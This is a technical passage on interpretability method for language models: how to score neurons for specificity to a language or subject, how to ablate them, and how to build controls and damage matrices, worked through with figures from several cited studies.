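A threshold of 0.60 is easy to pass with two domains, but with eight, a neuron that is ten times as active on one domain as on the average of the others fails. Researchers therefore can't compare the number of neurons above 0.60 between a study of four domains and a study of seven. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison because they use four subjects and four language and code domains.

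A threshold on the ratio itself would mean the same thing for any number of domains. A threshold on the share minus 1/K corrects for the number of domains only roughly. If the share must be at least 0.35 above 1/K, the minimum ratio is 5.7 with two domains, 4.5 with four and 6.3 with eight. These values vary much less than the 1.5, 4.5 and 10.5 that result from a fixed share threshold of 0.6.

None of these versions shows how the rest of a neuron's activity is distributed across the other domains. A neuron with mean activations of 6.5, 4, 0 and 0 on four domains has a share of 0.62 on the first domain and passes. It is almost five times as active on that domain as on the average of the others, but only 1.6 times as active as on the second. A researcher who wants neurons for a single domain could also require a minimum ratio between the highest and second-highest mean activations.

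If a new domain resembles the one a neuron responds to most, adding it sharply lowers the neuron's share for that original domain, as Portuguese did for the Spanish neuron in the earlier example. This can decide whether the neuron passes. If a neuron's activations on four domains are 6, 1, 1 and 1, its share for the first is 6/9, or 0.67. Adding a fifth domain with an activation of 6 lowers that share to 6/15, or 0.40. The neuron would then fail any threshold above 0.50, because two equal shares can't both exceed one half.

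This happens in real models with Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. The distribution-aware method, which compares seven languages including these two, found 780 French neurons and 915 Indonesian neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 27 Chinese ones. Overriding those 27 raised the model's average negative log-likelihood per token on Chinese text (higher means worse prediction) by only about 0.01.

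The method also looks for neurons that separate a small group of languages from the rest, and it found 232 that separate Chinese and Japanese from the others. Overriding these raised the surprise by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A researcher who looked only for neurons specific to Chinese alone would miss them and might conclude that the model has almost nothing specific to Chinese. Chinese was among the clearest domains for Armstrong and colleagues, but their comparison included no Japanese text. If it had, many of their Chinese neurons might have fallen below 0.60.

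Two of the academic subjects, biomedical questions and elementary science, partly overlap. Elementary science questions contain a fair amount of biology, so a true biology neuron should respond to some of them. If its activations were 6 on biomedical questions, 3 on elementary science and 1 on each of the other two subjects, the biomedical share of its total would be 0.55 and it would fail. Without elementary science, the share would be 0.75. The overlap made the test harder for biology than for the other subjects, but it can't explain why no neuron passed for quantitative reasoning or the humanities. Merging overlapping subjects before calculating the shares would avoid the problem, as would reporting the results with and without them.

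### Neurons that fire rarely

The domain share averages over all tokens, so it tends to be higher for neurons that are moderately active throughout a domain than for neurons that respond strongly to a few of the domain's words.

Suppose a neuron normally has an absolute activation of 0.1, but reaches 5 on 1% of the tokens in biology questions, perhaps on the names of enzymes. It never does so for the other three subjects. Its mean on biology is

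0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.149,

and its mean on each other subject is 0.1. Its biology share is 0.149 / 0.449, or 0.33. When this neuron fires, it is fifty times as active as usual and the text is always about biology, yet it comes nowhere near 0.60. To get there it would have to fire on about 7% of biology tokens.

The result depends heavily on the neuron's resting level. With a resting activation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same neuron would have a share of 0.67 and would pass. A closed gate rarely brings the activation to exactly zero, and the small absolute values add up over the 99% of tokens on which the neuron is at rest.

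This affects some domains more than others. Nearly every token of a Chinese text is recognisably Chinese, so a neuron that detects Chinese can be active almost throughout. In a biology question, most tokens are words such as "which" and "the", and only a few are specific to biology. A threshold on average activity therefore makes subject neurons harder to find than language neurons, even if the model has equally specialised neurons for both. Finding no subject neurons above 0.60 doesn't rule out neurons that respond only to a subject's technical terms.

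One remedy is to average a neuron's activation over only the tokens on which it is most active. If the researcher took the top 1% of tokens in each subject, the neuron in the example would have a mean of 5 on biology and 0.1 on each other subject, for a share of 0.94. But one odd token could then produce a high share, so this score needs far more text than an average over all tokens, and a second sample to confirm that the neuron responds to the same thing.

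### Leaving out the most active neurons

Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most active 0.1% of neurons, which they call the backbone, from every selected set. In Mistral-7B, the backbone is about 459 neurons.

A backbone neuron wouldn't normally be selected as a language neuron, because its share is close to 0.25 for every language. It is more likely to be selected where all the shares are close together, as they are for academic subjects. A neuron with activations of 50, 40, 40 and 40 has a share of 0.29 for the first subject, which might put it in the top 2%. Ablating it would remove a very large contribution on all four subjects, but the loss would look subject-specific to a researcher who tested only the first.

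Armstrong and colleagues also draw the random control from the remaining 99.9% of neurons. They subtract the control's damage from the damage done by the selected set, so a control that broke the model would make the selected set look harmless or even beneficial. Without the exclusion, a random 2% of Mistral-7B's neurons would contain about nine backbone neurons on average, and Qin and colleagues broke a model of similar size by zeroing five well-chosen units.

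Ranking by the average over domains can discard neurons that are specific to one domain. A neuron with an activation of 40 on Chinese and 0.1 on English, Spanish and code has an average of about 10. That might well put it among the most active 0.1%, and the rule would then discard a nearly perfect Chinese neuron with a share of 0.99. Ranking by each neuron's lowest activity on any domain would keep this neuron and still remove those that are active everywhere. The rule can also miss a neuron that is only moderately active but has a very large output vector, because activation alone doesn't determine how much a neuron adds to the residual stream.

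Results from Kabakibo and colleagues give a rough idea of how many neurons are highly active on every task. They wanted to run models on small devices by loading only the most useful neurons, so they ranked neurons by raw activity, without comparing tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they took the most active 40% of neurons in each layer for question answering, summarisation and translation. Any two of these sets overlapped by 68% to 72%. The overlap suits their purpose, but it means that high activity on a task is weak evidence that a neuron is specific to that task.

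### Overlap between selected sets

If a model has separate modules for two domains, the sets selected for those domains should have few neurons in common. The usual measure of this is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for sets with no shared neurons to 1 for identical sets.

Two sets drawn at random will also share some neurons. If each contains a fraction ρ of the model's N neurons, they are expected to have ρ²N neurons in common. Together they contain 2ρN − ρ²N different neurons, so the expected overlap is about

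ρ²N / (2ρN − ρ²N) = ρ / (2 − ρ).

The expected Jaccard overlap between two random sets is 0.0005 for sets of 0.1% of neurons, 0.0101 for sets of 2%, and 0.25 for sets of 40%. Kabakibo and colleagues also report an overlap of 24% to 26% between tasks for sets of 40%, and take this as evidence that each task has its own neurons. If they mean Jaccard overlap, random sets would produce the same result. If they mean the fraction of one set that also appears in the other, random sets would overlap by 40%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 68% to 72% from what looks like the same comparison, so it is weak evidence for task-specific neurons.

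An overlap is easier to interpret with an upper reference point as well, which the researcher can get by selecting neurons for the *same* domain twice from different texts. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, report both reference points. They looked for the units of BERT, an older text-encoding model, that help a probe distinguish AI-written text from human writing. These units are numbers in the residual stream. For each of six AI text generators, they repeated the selection on 15 different portions of the data. The average overlap was 0.67 to 0.76 between selections for the same generator and 0.073 between sets for different generators. Chance would give about 0.003. Different generators share many more units than random sets would, but far fewer than two selections for the same generator. The upper figure is somewhat inflated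 because the portions of data shared many texts.

The same check would be useful for academic subjects. When shares are close together, a slightly different sample of questions could change which neurons fall in the top 2%. If a second sample of biology questions produced a mostly different set of "biomedical" neurons, the first set would be largely noise.

**Sets ranked by share.** Domain shares need a different baseline because each neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. With only two domains, the neurons with the highest shares for one have the lowest shares for the other. The top 2% for each would therefore have no neurons in common, even if the activations were random noise. With four domains, a neuron can belong to two sets if it has a share of, say, 0.45 for each, but the fixed total still keeps the overlap below the chance value of 0.0101.

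Armstrong and colleagues find little overlap between their language and code sets. The largest overlap between any two is 0.0029, for Spanish and Chinese in Mistral-7B, or about 53 shared neurons compared with 184 expected by chance. They attribute the separation to training data in which each language has its own tokens. But five of their six pairs of subjects also have overlaps below 0.002 in all three models, even though the study finds no subject modules. Ranking by share gives nearly disjoint sets in both cases, so disjointness is not evidence of modules.

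The biomedical and elementary science sets are the exception. They overlap by 0.0115 to 0.0162, which is above chance despite the competition. A fair number of neurons must respond to both domains, plausibly because both sets of questions include some of the same biology.

Attribution patching scores each neuron separately for each task, so a high score on one task doesn't lower the score on another. Overlaps between sets chosen this way can therefore be high or low, and so they are better evidence. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and found an average overlap of 3.0% between tasks from different cognitive domains. This is well below the overlap between tasks from the same domain but about 60 times the overlap between random sets, so the domains are separate only in comparison with tasks from the same domain.

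### How the results change with the threshold

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with four thresholds, from the top 0.05% to the top 5% of neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, these thresholds select from roughly 900 to 88,000 neurons per task. They measured the overlap in six models, but measured the loss of accuracy from ablation only in Qwen2.5-32B, always on a different task from the one used to select the neurons.

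| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Ratio | Accuracy loss, same domain (points) | Accuracy loss, different domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

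The difference between same-domain and cross-domain tasks is statistically significant at every threshold, so there is some specialisation whichever cut-off is used. But the cut-off affects how strong the specialisation appears. A researcher who had tried only the top 0.05% could describe the model as strongly modular, with nearly thirteen times as much damage inside a domain as outside it. Another who had tried only the top 5% would report that ablating neurons for one domain lowered accuracy in the others by almost 17 points, which suggests that the domains can't be removed separately.

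Han and colleagues explain that the most specialised neurons rank highest, and that a wider threshold adds neurons that many tasks use a little. They add that overlaps between very large sets must rise for mathematical reasons. This second effect seems small here. Random 5% sets would overlap by about 2.6%, and subtracting this from both overlaps in the last row only raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the decline therefore reflects how specialisation is distributed among the neurons.

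The choice of summary also matters. As the sets widen, the ratio of the two accuracy losses falls from 12.9 to 2.6, but the difference between them grows from about 14 points to 26. The wider sets do more domain-specific damage, along with much more damage to everything else. Ratios are also sensitive to small changes when the loss in other domains is only one or two points. For the top 0.1% in Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues give a ratio of 9.0 in this analysis and 11.4 in another table, so a gap of two or three between ratios of this size is weak evidence of a real difference.

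The same decline appears with a different score and different domains. The distribution-aware method selects neurons up to a chosen percentile of its ranking. In both models tested, its selectivity (the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others) fell steadily as the percentile rose. The comparison with LAPE across thresholds used the same number of neurons for both methods each time. Otherwise, a method that selected fewer neurons might look more selective only because it stopped nearer the top of its ranking.

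For these reasons, it is better to report a curve than a single threshold. At each step, the curve should show the damage to the target domain, the damage to other domains and the damage from a random control of the same size. Armstrong and colleagues vary the ablated fraction from 0.5% to 20% and plot the damage each set does to its own domain, after subtracting the random control. The damage to other domains should be plotted alongside it, since Han and colleagues' results show that both can rise together. Reporting the lowest share in each selected set would also help readers see whether a "biology set" contains neurons that clearly prefer biology.

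A researcher who needs a single threshold for the main result should choose it before running the ablations. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the point on the curve where the model looks most or least modular. Blicharz and Grunwald fixed their selection settings before analysing any results, choosing the settings under which repeated selections agreed best with each other. This criterion favours a stable set of neurons, whether or not removing them does any damage.

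## Removing the neurons and choosing controls

The researcher now runs the model without the selected neurons. This involves choosing a value to replace each neuron's activation and other neurons to remove for comparison.

### Overriding activations while the model runs

Researchers usually ablate neurons with a hook, a small function that runs at a chosen point each time the model processes text. Armstrong and colleagues attach one in every layer, just before the down-projection matrix, which holds the neurons' output vectors. In Mistral-7B, each hook receives its layer's 14,336 activations at every token, sets the selected ones to zero and passes on the rest unchanged. The weights stay the same, so removing the hooks restores the original model.

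Zeroing a neuron's activation at every token has the same effect as deleting its output vector. Zeroing individual weights is different. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) rank single weights by the product of the weight and its gradient, and zero the top 1%. A neuron in Mistral-7B has over 12,000 weights, so it could lose a few and keep working in an altered form. Results from this kind of ablation therefore don't show what any particular neuron does.

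A hook can also act at a single position, such as the last token of a question, where the model predicts its answer. This usually does less damage, because attention blocks in later layers can still read information from earlier tokens, where the neurons work normally. Ablating at the last token tests whether the neurons help to produce the answer, while ablating at every token also tests whether they help to process the question. If the model writes out a long solution, a hook at every token also affects each new token, and one wrong number early on can make later steps wrong. This makes performance losses on long solutions hard to compare with those on one-token answers.

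### What to put in a neuron's place

Replacing an activation with zero is the simplest option. It makes sense if the neuron contributes nothing when it has nothing to respond to, as is roughly true of many SwiGLU neurons when their gate is closed. But if a neuron's activation is always near 2, later layers have learned to work with that constant contribution, and zeroing the neuron removes it along with any information the neuron carries. Li and Subramani (2026) object more generally in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

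Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a corpus. This keeps the neuron's constant contribution and removes only the variation around it. The choice of corpus matters a great deal. If a neuron's activation is 3 on all Chinese text and the researcher takes the mean over Chinese text, the replacement is also 3 and the ablation does nothing on that text. Li and Subramani average over altered versions of each task's prompts, separately for each token position, so the replacement preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as their layout.

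Han and colleagues replace each activation with a **counterfactual value**, the activation of the same neuron on an alternative version of the problem. To ablate neurons on "86 + 15", for example, they insert the values from "86 + 16". This needs two inputs whose tokens line up. A 512-token passage of Chinese has no obvious counterpart, since its English translation would differ in length and word order. This option therefore suits short tasks better than running text.

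*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find this value, they sort the neuron's activations on a corpus into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. The result can differ considerably from the mean. A neuron near 0 on 90% of tokens and near 5 on the rest has a mean of about 0.5, a value it may never take.

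They reason that a neuron has a default value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Replacing the neuron's value with any constant removes the information in those departures, but a constant far from the default also adds noise to the residual stream. They tested this on units inside attention blocks, not on feed-forward neurons. When they ablated a random half of these units in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. The advantage of peak values was small and didn't hold in every test. With 90% of the units ablated in RoBERTa, an older text model, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peak values.

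**An optimised constant.** Li and Subramani also describe optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant minimises the model's loss on a chosen set of texts. Any damage that remains on those texts can't come from a badly chosen constant. But the researcher has to search for thousands of constants, and the choice of texts matters here too. The best constant for Chinese text alone may be the neuron's usual value on Chinese, which would hide the neuron's role in signalling the language.

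Two invented neurons show how these options differ on a Chinese sentence. The "Chinese detector" has an activation of 3 on Chinese and 0.1 on English, Spanish and code. The "always-active neuron" is neuron A from the scoring example, which averages 2.0 in every domain. Its activation is 2.2 on this sentence and 1.8 on the other sentence of the minimal pair.

| Replacement | Chinese detector (normally 3) | Always-active neuron (normally 2.2) |
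|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all four domains | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Mean over Chinese text | 3 | 2.0 |
| Most common value over all four domains | 0.1 | about 2.0 |
| Value from the paired Chinese sentence | 3 | 1.8 |

Setting activations to zero removes the Chinese signal, but it also removes the constant part of the always-active neuron's activation. Replacing them with the Chinese mean or with values from the paired sentence leaves the Chinese signal in place, so neither replacement would show whether the model needs that signal.

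### Values the model never meets

Han and colleagues avoid setting activations to zero in their main analysis because zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range. The model may then perform badly because it is in a state that never came up in training, not because it has lost the neuron's information. Replacing activations with their mean can cause the same problem.

Zero is often a normal value for a single SwiGLU neuron, but zeroing many neurons together can produce an abnormal combination of values. All of a model's Chinese detectors may be close to zero on English text, but they are never all close to zero on Chinese text. Zeroing 9,175 neurons at once could give later layers Chinese words without the usual signals that the text is Chinese.

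Zeroing neurons can make a model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a negative log-likelihood of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms). When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the Chinese set, the negative log-likelihood on Chinese was 8.58 nats higher than with their random control. If the control's value was above about 1.8 nats, the ablated model did worse than uniform guessing, so it must have confidently predicted wrong tokens. It might have switched to English, which would fit the idea that these neurons signal Chinese, or its later layers might have been reacting to an abnormal input. The size of the loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

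Counterfactual values avoid much of this problem, because each neuron gets a value it has on a very similar input. But they also push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 higher than the other answer's on the original problem and 3 lower on the alternative. If the ablated neurons account for 60% of this 6-logit difference and their effects are additive, counterfactual values lower the right answer's advantage by 3.6 logits, and the model gets the problem wrong. Values halfway between the two versions would remove the same information but lower the advantage by only 1.8 logits, so the model would still be right.

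Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call counterfactual ablation "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". A large loss under this method shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that the model would fail without them.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when they took replacement values from unrelated inputs. When they ablated half the attention units in Mistral 7B this way, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%, compared with about 50% for the three kinds of constant. Values from text written by another language model did more damage than values from random characters or random tokens, which suggests that much of the harm came from contradictory information rather than strange individual values.

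### How much the choice changes the result

Han and colleagues compared three replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain, with the loss on tasks from the other three domains in brackets.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
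| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Removing each set of neurons lowers accuracy more within that set's own domain than outside it, whichever value replaces the activations. The size of the loss depends on the replacement value, and counterfactual values lower accuracy two to eight times as much as the alternatives. On physical reasoning, accuracy falls by 14.9 points with counterfactual values but by 1.8 points under mean ablation, which leaves the model performing almost as well as before. The choice of replacement value therefore matters for any claim that the model needs these neurons.

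Attribution patching also favours counterfactual values here, because it picks the neurons for which a counterfactual replacement should do the most harm. The difference between the ablation methods might be smaller for neurons chosen by their estimated effect when set to zero.

In counterfactual ablation, the researchers replace the language neurons' values during an arithmetic task with their values on another arithmetic problem. The model has to parse "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" in the same way, so its language neurons are probably about equally active on both. Arithmetic would then survive the replacement even if it depended on those neurons, and the loss of 0.4 points in other domains would be weak evidence that they are separate from language. Setting the neurons to zero removes their steady contribution, and the other domains still lose only 0.7 points, as the zero column shows. This makes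 the separation much more convincing, at least for sets of neurons this small.

Zero ablation and mean ablation also gave similar results for Li and Subramani, who selected neurons for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and ablated each set on every task. Across the 180 combinations of model, set and task, the losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 for one way of selecting neurons and 0.80 for another. The sets looked more specific under mean ablation. With the first selection method, a task lost 29.4 points more when its own neurons were zeroed than when other tasks' neurons were, and this difference was 36.1 points under mean ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 points under zero ablation to 32.2 under mean ablation. Zeroing probably does some general harm that mean ablation avoids.

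A researcher can run both ablation methods with little extra work. If a set of neurons looks domain-specific under only one of them, the result may come from the replacement value.

### What a random control has to match

A random control measures the general harm of losing neurons only if the random neurons resemble the selected ones in everything except their domain.

Armstrong and colleagues match their control neurons to the domain-specific neurons only in number. Controls should match at least in number, because removing more neurons tends to do more damage, but this doesn't account for where the neurons are or how active they are.

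The selected Spanish and Chinese neurons are mostly in the final layers, while a random set spreads evenly through the model. Removing 2% evenly takes about 287 neurons from each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. In the extreme case where all 9,175 selected neurons were in the last four layers, each of those layers would lose about 2,294, or 16%. A control that removes 2% from every layer doesn't measure the harm of removing 16% from one. Losses in late layers may also be harder to compensate for because few layers remain after them.

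For a control matched by layer, the researcher can count the selected neurons in each layer and draw the same number at random from that layer. Cui and colleagues instead change the selection for one of their ablations, taking 1% of the weights from each component of every layer so that the damage is not concentrated in one layer.

The neurons' uneven spread across layers probably doesn't explain the main result for Chinese. Ablating the Chinese set in Mistral-7B raised the negative log-likelihood on English by only 0.013 nats relative to the control, whereas a general weakening of the last layers should have harmed English as well. A control matched by layer matters more when the effect is small or the researcher tests only one domain.

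Ablating a random set of weakly active neurons removes much less from the residual stream than ablating a selected set of strongly active ones, even if both sets come from the same layers. To match the two sets, the researcher could group neurons by the size of their contribution to the residual stream and draw each random neuron from the same group as a selected one. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Li and Subramani match their controls in this way.

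The researcher would have to measure each neuron's contribution on the domain being tested. The Chinese detector in the earlier example has an average activation of 0.83 over four domains but 3 on Chinese. A control neuron with an activation of 0.83 on every domain would match that average, but removing it would take away far less on Chinese text.

Some researchers ablate attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) and whole feed-forward blocks instead of neurons. The control then needs the same proportion of each. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward blocks make up only about 4% of these components but up to 41% of the sets that Li and Subramani selected, so a control matched only by count would contain mostly attention heads. Li and Subramani therefore match both the number and the type of components, and draw the control from outside the selected set.

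Matching can fail if too few units are left outside the selected set. In the same model, the top 10% of components for addition included all 28 feed-forward blocks on average, which left none for a matched control. The same thing can happen with neurons if the selected set takes more than half of a layer.

Cui and colleagues raise a problem with ablations that break the whole model. When they zeroed the weights that mattered most across languages, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state will do badly on almost any test, so comparing it with a random ablation that leaves the model working doesn't show that the removed weights had a specific function. They suggest increasing the ablation gradually and comparing it with other ablations that damage language modelling equally overall. For domain neurons, the researcher could enlarge the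 random set until its average damage over all domains equals that of the Chinese set, then check whether removing the Chinese set does more damage to Chinese than removing the random set does.

### Another domain's set as the control

Han and colleagues use the neurons selected for other domains as their control and have no random set. This matches the control to the tested set in size and scoring method. It also largely matches them by layer, since in their models the sets for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, although language has additional neurons in early layers.

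However, the other domain's neurons may have a real effect on the domain being tested. If formal reasoning relies partly on physical-reasoning neurons, ablating those neurons overstates the general harm and makes the formal-reasoning set look less specific than it is. This error at least biases the test against finding modules. A random set is still useful for interpreting small losses. Without one, a two-point loss from ablating another domain's neurons could mean that the domains share some neurons, or that removing *any* 0.1% of neurons lowers the score by about two points.

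The Spanish set is a better control for the Chinese set than the English or code set would be, because English and code neurons were spread evenly through the layers in the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested.

### How many random draws

Removing one random set of neurons can do more damage than removing another of the same size, especially if a few neurons matter much more than the rest. If Mistral-7B had 50 such neurons outside the backbone, a random 2% sample would contain one of them on average, but about 36% of samples would contain none. A researcher who drew only one sample could easily conclude that removing random neurons is harmless.

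Pochinkov and colleagues repeated their random ablations with three seeds, so that each run removed a different random set of units. With half the attention units set to zero, the spread in accuracy was ±0.5 percentage points in Mistral 7B, ±2.8 in OPT 1.3B and ±3.8 in RoBERTa. In an image classifier, the random choice of units mattered more than the choice of replacement value. The spread was as high as ±5.4 points under mean ablation, while the average results for peak, mean and zero ablation were within one point of each other. These sets were much larger than 2% of a model's neurons, so the spreads may differ for sets of that size.

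Armstrong and colleagues give one control score per model, with no measure of spread, for a test of school mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the random set raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. They attribute this to sampling variability, which is plausible because they put the rise at only 1.4 standard errors. Measuring each loss from the raised control score makes the losses look larger, although they say it makes their results for this model conservative. For example, ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy to 18.7%, which is 17.3 points below the control but only 12.0 points below the intact model.

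It would be better to draw many random sets and report their average and their standard deviation. The researcher can then count how many of them do at least as much damage as the selected set. If r out of R random sets do, the probability of such a result by chance is about

(r + 1) / (R + 1).

Even if no random set of neurons does as much damage as the selected set, comparing against a single random set gives a p-value of 1/2. It takes 19 random sets to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. This is practical for language tests, because each set only requires running the model on a few hundred passages.

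Repeatedly drawing random sets of neurons doesn't measure the error from the choice of test texts. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* estimates that error by repeatedly resampling its 44 test sentences per language and recalculating the damage. This shows how much the result might change with different sentences, but not with different random neurons. A researcher can estimate both kinds of variation together by testing each random set on a new resample of the texts.

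## Building and reading a damage matrix

The ablation runs produce a test score for each ablated set on each domain. With four domains, there are four selected sets and a random control, which gives 20 scores, plus four from the intact model. The researcher turns these scores into a damage matrix with 16 cells, one for each selected set on each domain.

### What a cell contains

Each cell is the loss on domain d from ablating the set for domain d′, minus the loss on d from ablating the random control. Both losses start from the intact model's score, which therefore cancels. For negative log-likelihood (NLL), this leaves

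D(d′, d) = NLL_d(S_d′) − NLL_d(R),

where S_d′ is the set selected for d′ and R is the random set. For accuracy, where lower is worse, the two terms swap places. In both cases, a positive cell means that the selected set did more harm than random neurons.

Suppose a model's NLL on Chinese is 2.0 nats when it is intact, 2.3 without the random set, 5.3 without the Chinese set and 2.2 without the Spanish set. Subtracting the random-set NLL gives 3.0 for the Chinese set's cell and −0.1 for the Spanish set's. The Spanish set's value is negative because a random set contains some neurons that the model uses for Chinese, while a set chosen for Spanish contains few of them. If a model has separate parts for its domains, we should expect slightly negative off-diagonal cells.

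Armstrong and colleagues use the same random set for every row of a matrix, so they subtract the same number from every cell in a column. This can't change which set damages Chinese most, or its margin over the other sets. It can change which domain the Chinese set damages most, because the number subtracted differs between columns. An unlucky random draw therefore distorts comparisons along a row but not down a column. Le and Li draw a separate random set to match each selected set, so an unlucky draw can distort both kinds of comparison.

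### Why rows and columns are both needed

Each row of the matrix shows whether ablating a set of neurons lowers performance only on that set's own domain, and each column shows whether performance on a domain drops most when its own set is ablated. A set can pass one of these checks for reasons unrelated to specialisation.

A row can mislead if one domain is easy to disrupt. Le and Li selected neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the base version of Llama 2 7B, then ablated the same neurons in the chat version. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 percentage points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2, which looks very specific. But the English and Chinese sets also damaged Vietnamese most. The English set lowered Vietnamese by 7.0 points and English by 3.1. Vietnamese is evidently easy to disrupt in this model, which explains part of the pattern in the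 Vietnamese row. The Vietnamese column still gives some evidence of specialisation, since Vietnamese lost 5.0 points more from its own set than from the English one.

A column can mislead if one set contains a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Ablating that set would do the most damage in every column, including its own, so the problem would be visible only in the set's row.

For any two domains a and b, the researcher can check for both problems at once by calculating

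D(a, a) + D(b, b) − D(a, b) − D(b, a).

If each cell were simply the destructiveness of the set plus the fragility of the domain, the sum of the two matched cells minus the two mismatched cells would be zero. For English and Vietnamese in the chat model, it is 3.1 + 12.0 − 7.0 − 2.9 = 5.2 points, so the damage also depends on which set is paired with which language. This is weaker than the double dissociation that neuropsychologists look for, which would also require the English set to harm English more than Vietnamese.

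### A worked example with three languages

Le and Li's main results for the base model form a small damage matrix. They tested English with MMLU, Chinese with C-Eval, a similar exam collection, and Vietnamese with Belebele, a reading test. The intact model scored 45.8%, 34.7% and 37.2% respectively. The table gives the loss in percentage points from zeroing each set of neurons that their relevance method selected. The numbers in brackets are those losses minus the loss from zeroing the matching random set.

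| Ablated set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 (7.7) | 6.7 (3.8) | 9.1 (8.7) |
| Chinese | 2.1 (0.1) | 1.6 (−1.5) | 3.8 (2.6) |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 (9.7) | 6.5 (4.5) | 14.9 (13.7) |

Vietnamese passes both checks with or without the control. Ablating its neuron set harms Vietnamese more than any other language, and ablating any other set harms Vietnamese less. The Vietnamese set is still far from exclusive, because ablating it also lowers the English score by more than 10 points.

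English narrowly passes both checks on the raw losses but fails both after subtraction. The English set then harms Vietnamese more than English, and the Vietnamese set harms English more than the English set does. This reversal depends on one random set that happened to produce a loss of 3.3 points in English and only 0.4 in Vietnamese. English narrowly passes both checks again if the control is the average of the three random sets, so we can't tell from these data whether these are English neurons.

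Chinese fails both checks. Its set did more damage to both other languages than to Chinese, and Chinese lost about four times as much from either of the other sets as from its own. The Chinese set also did less damage to Chinese than random neurons did, although the difference of 1.5 points may well be due to chance. Le and Li don't list the sizes of the three sets. If the Chinese set was much smaller than the other two, that would help explain why it damaged Chinese less than the other sets did, but not why it damaged Vietnamese more than Chinese.

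The Chinese set looks more specific on open-ended questions, where Le and Li had GPT-4o grade the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese set lowered the Chinese grade by 0.9, the English grade by 0.7 and the Vietnamese grade by 0.3, while ablating the matching random set lowered the Chinese grade by only 0.2. These neurons may matter more for writing Chinese than for choosing an answer to a Chinese exam question. Because the grades are noisy, Le and Li treat them only as supporting evidence.

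### LangSpec-F1

To summarise each row in one number, Le and Li introduced LangSpec-F1. Let Δ be the loss on the target language, M the largest loss on any other language, and S the intact model's score on the target language. Any improvement counts as a loss of zero. Then

precision = Δ / (Δ + M), recall = Δ / S,

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Each denominator also includes a tiny constant, omitted here. For Vietnamese, precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58 and recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, so the score is 0.47. English scores 0.33 and Chinese 0.08.

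The random set matched to Chinese scores 0.15, about twice as high as the Chinese set. On these tests, Le and Li's method beats both LAPE and random neurons for English and Vietnamese but not for Chinese, although they write that it does so in every setting. The margin for English is small on the open-ended questions, where their set scores 0.53 and the random one 0.44.

The sets selected by LAPE, the activation-based method, score 0.001 for English, 0.03 for Chinese and 0 for Vietnamese. Ablating them never lowered a test score by more than 1.2 points. LAPE's Chinese set has a precision of 1, because the Chinese test score fell by 0.6 points while the other two rose slightly. Its score is low only because its recall is below 0.02. A score near zero can therefore mean either that ablating a set harms the wrong language or that it barely harms any language.

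LangSpec-F1 can also be high for an ablation that damages the model generally. If an ablation left the model guessing on all three tests, each score would fall to about 25%, because the questions have four answer options. English would lose 20.8 points and Vietnamese, the next worst affected, would lose 12.2. English would then have a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.45 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.53, which is higher than that of any set in the table. The formula contains no control to correct for this.

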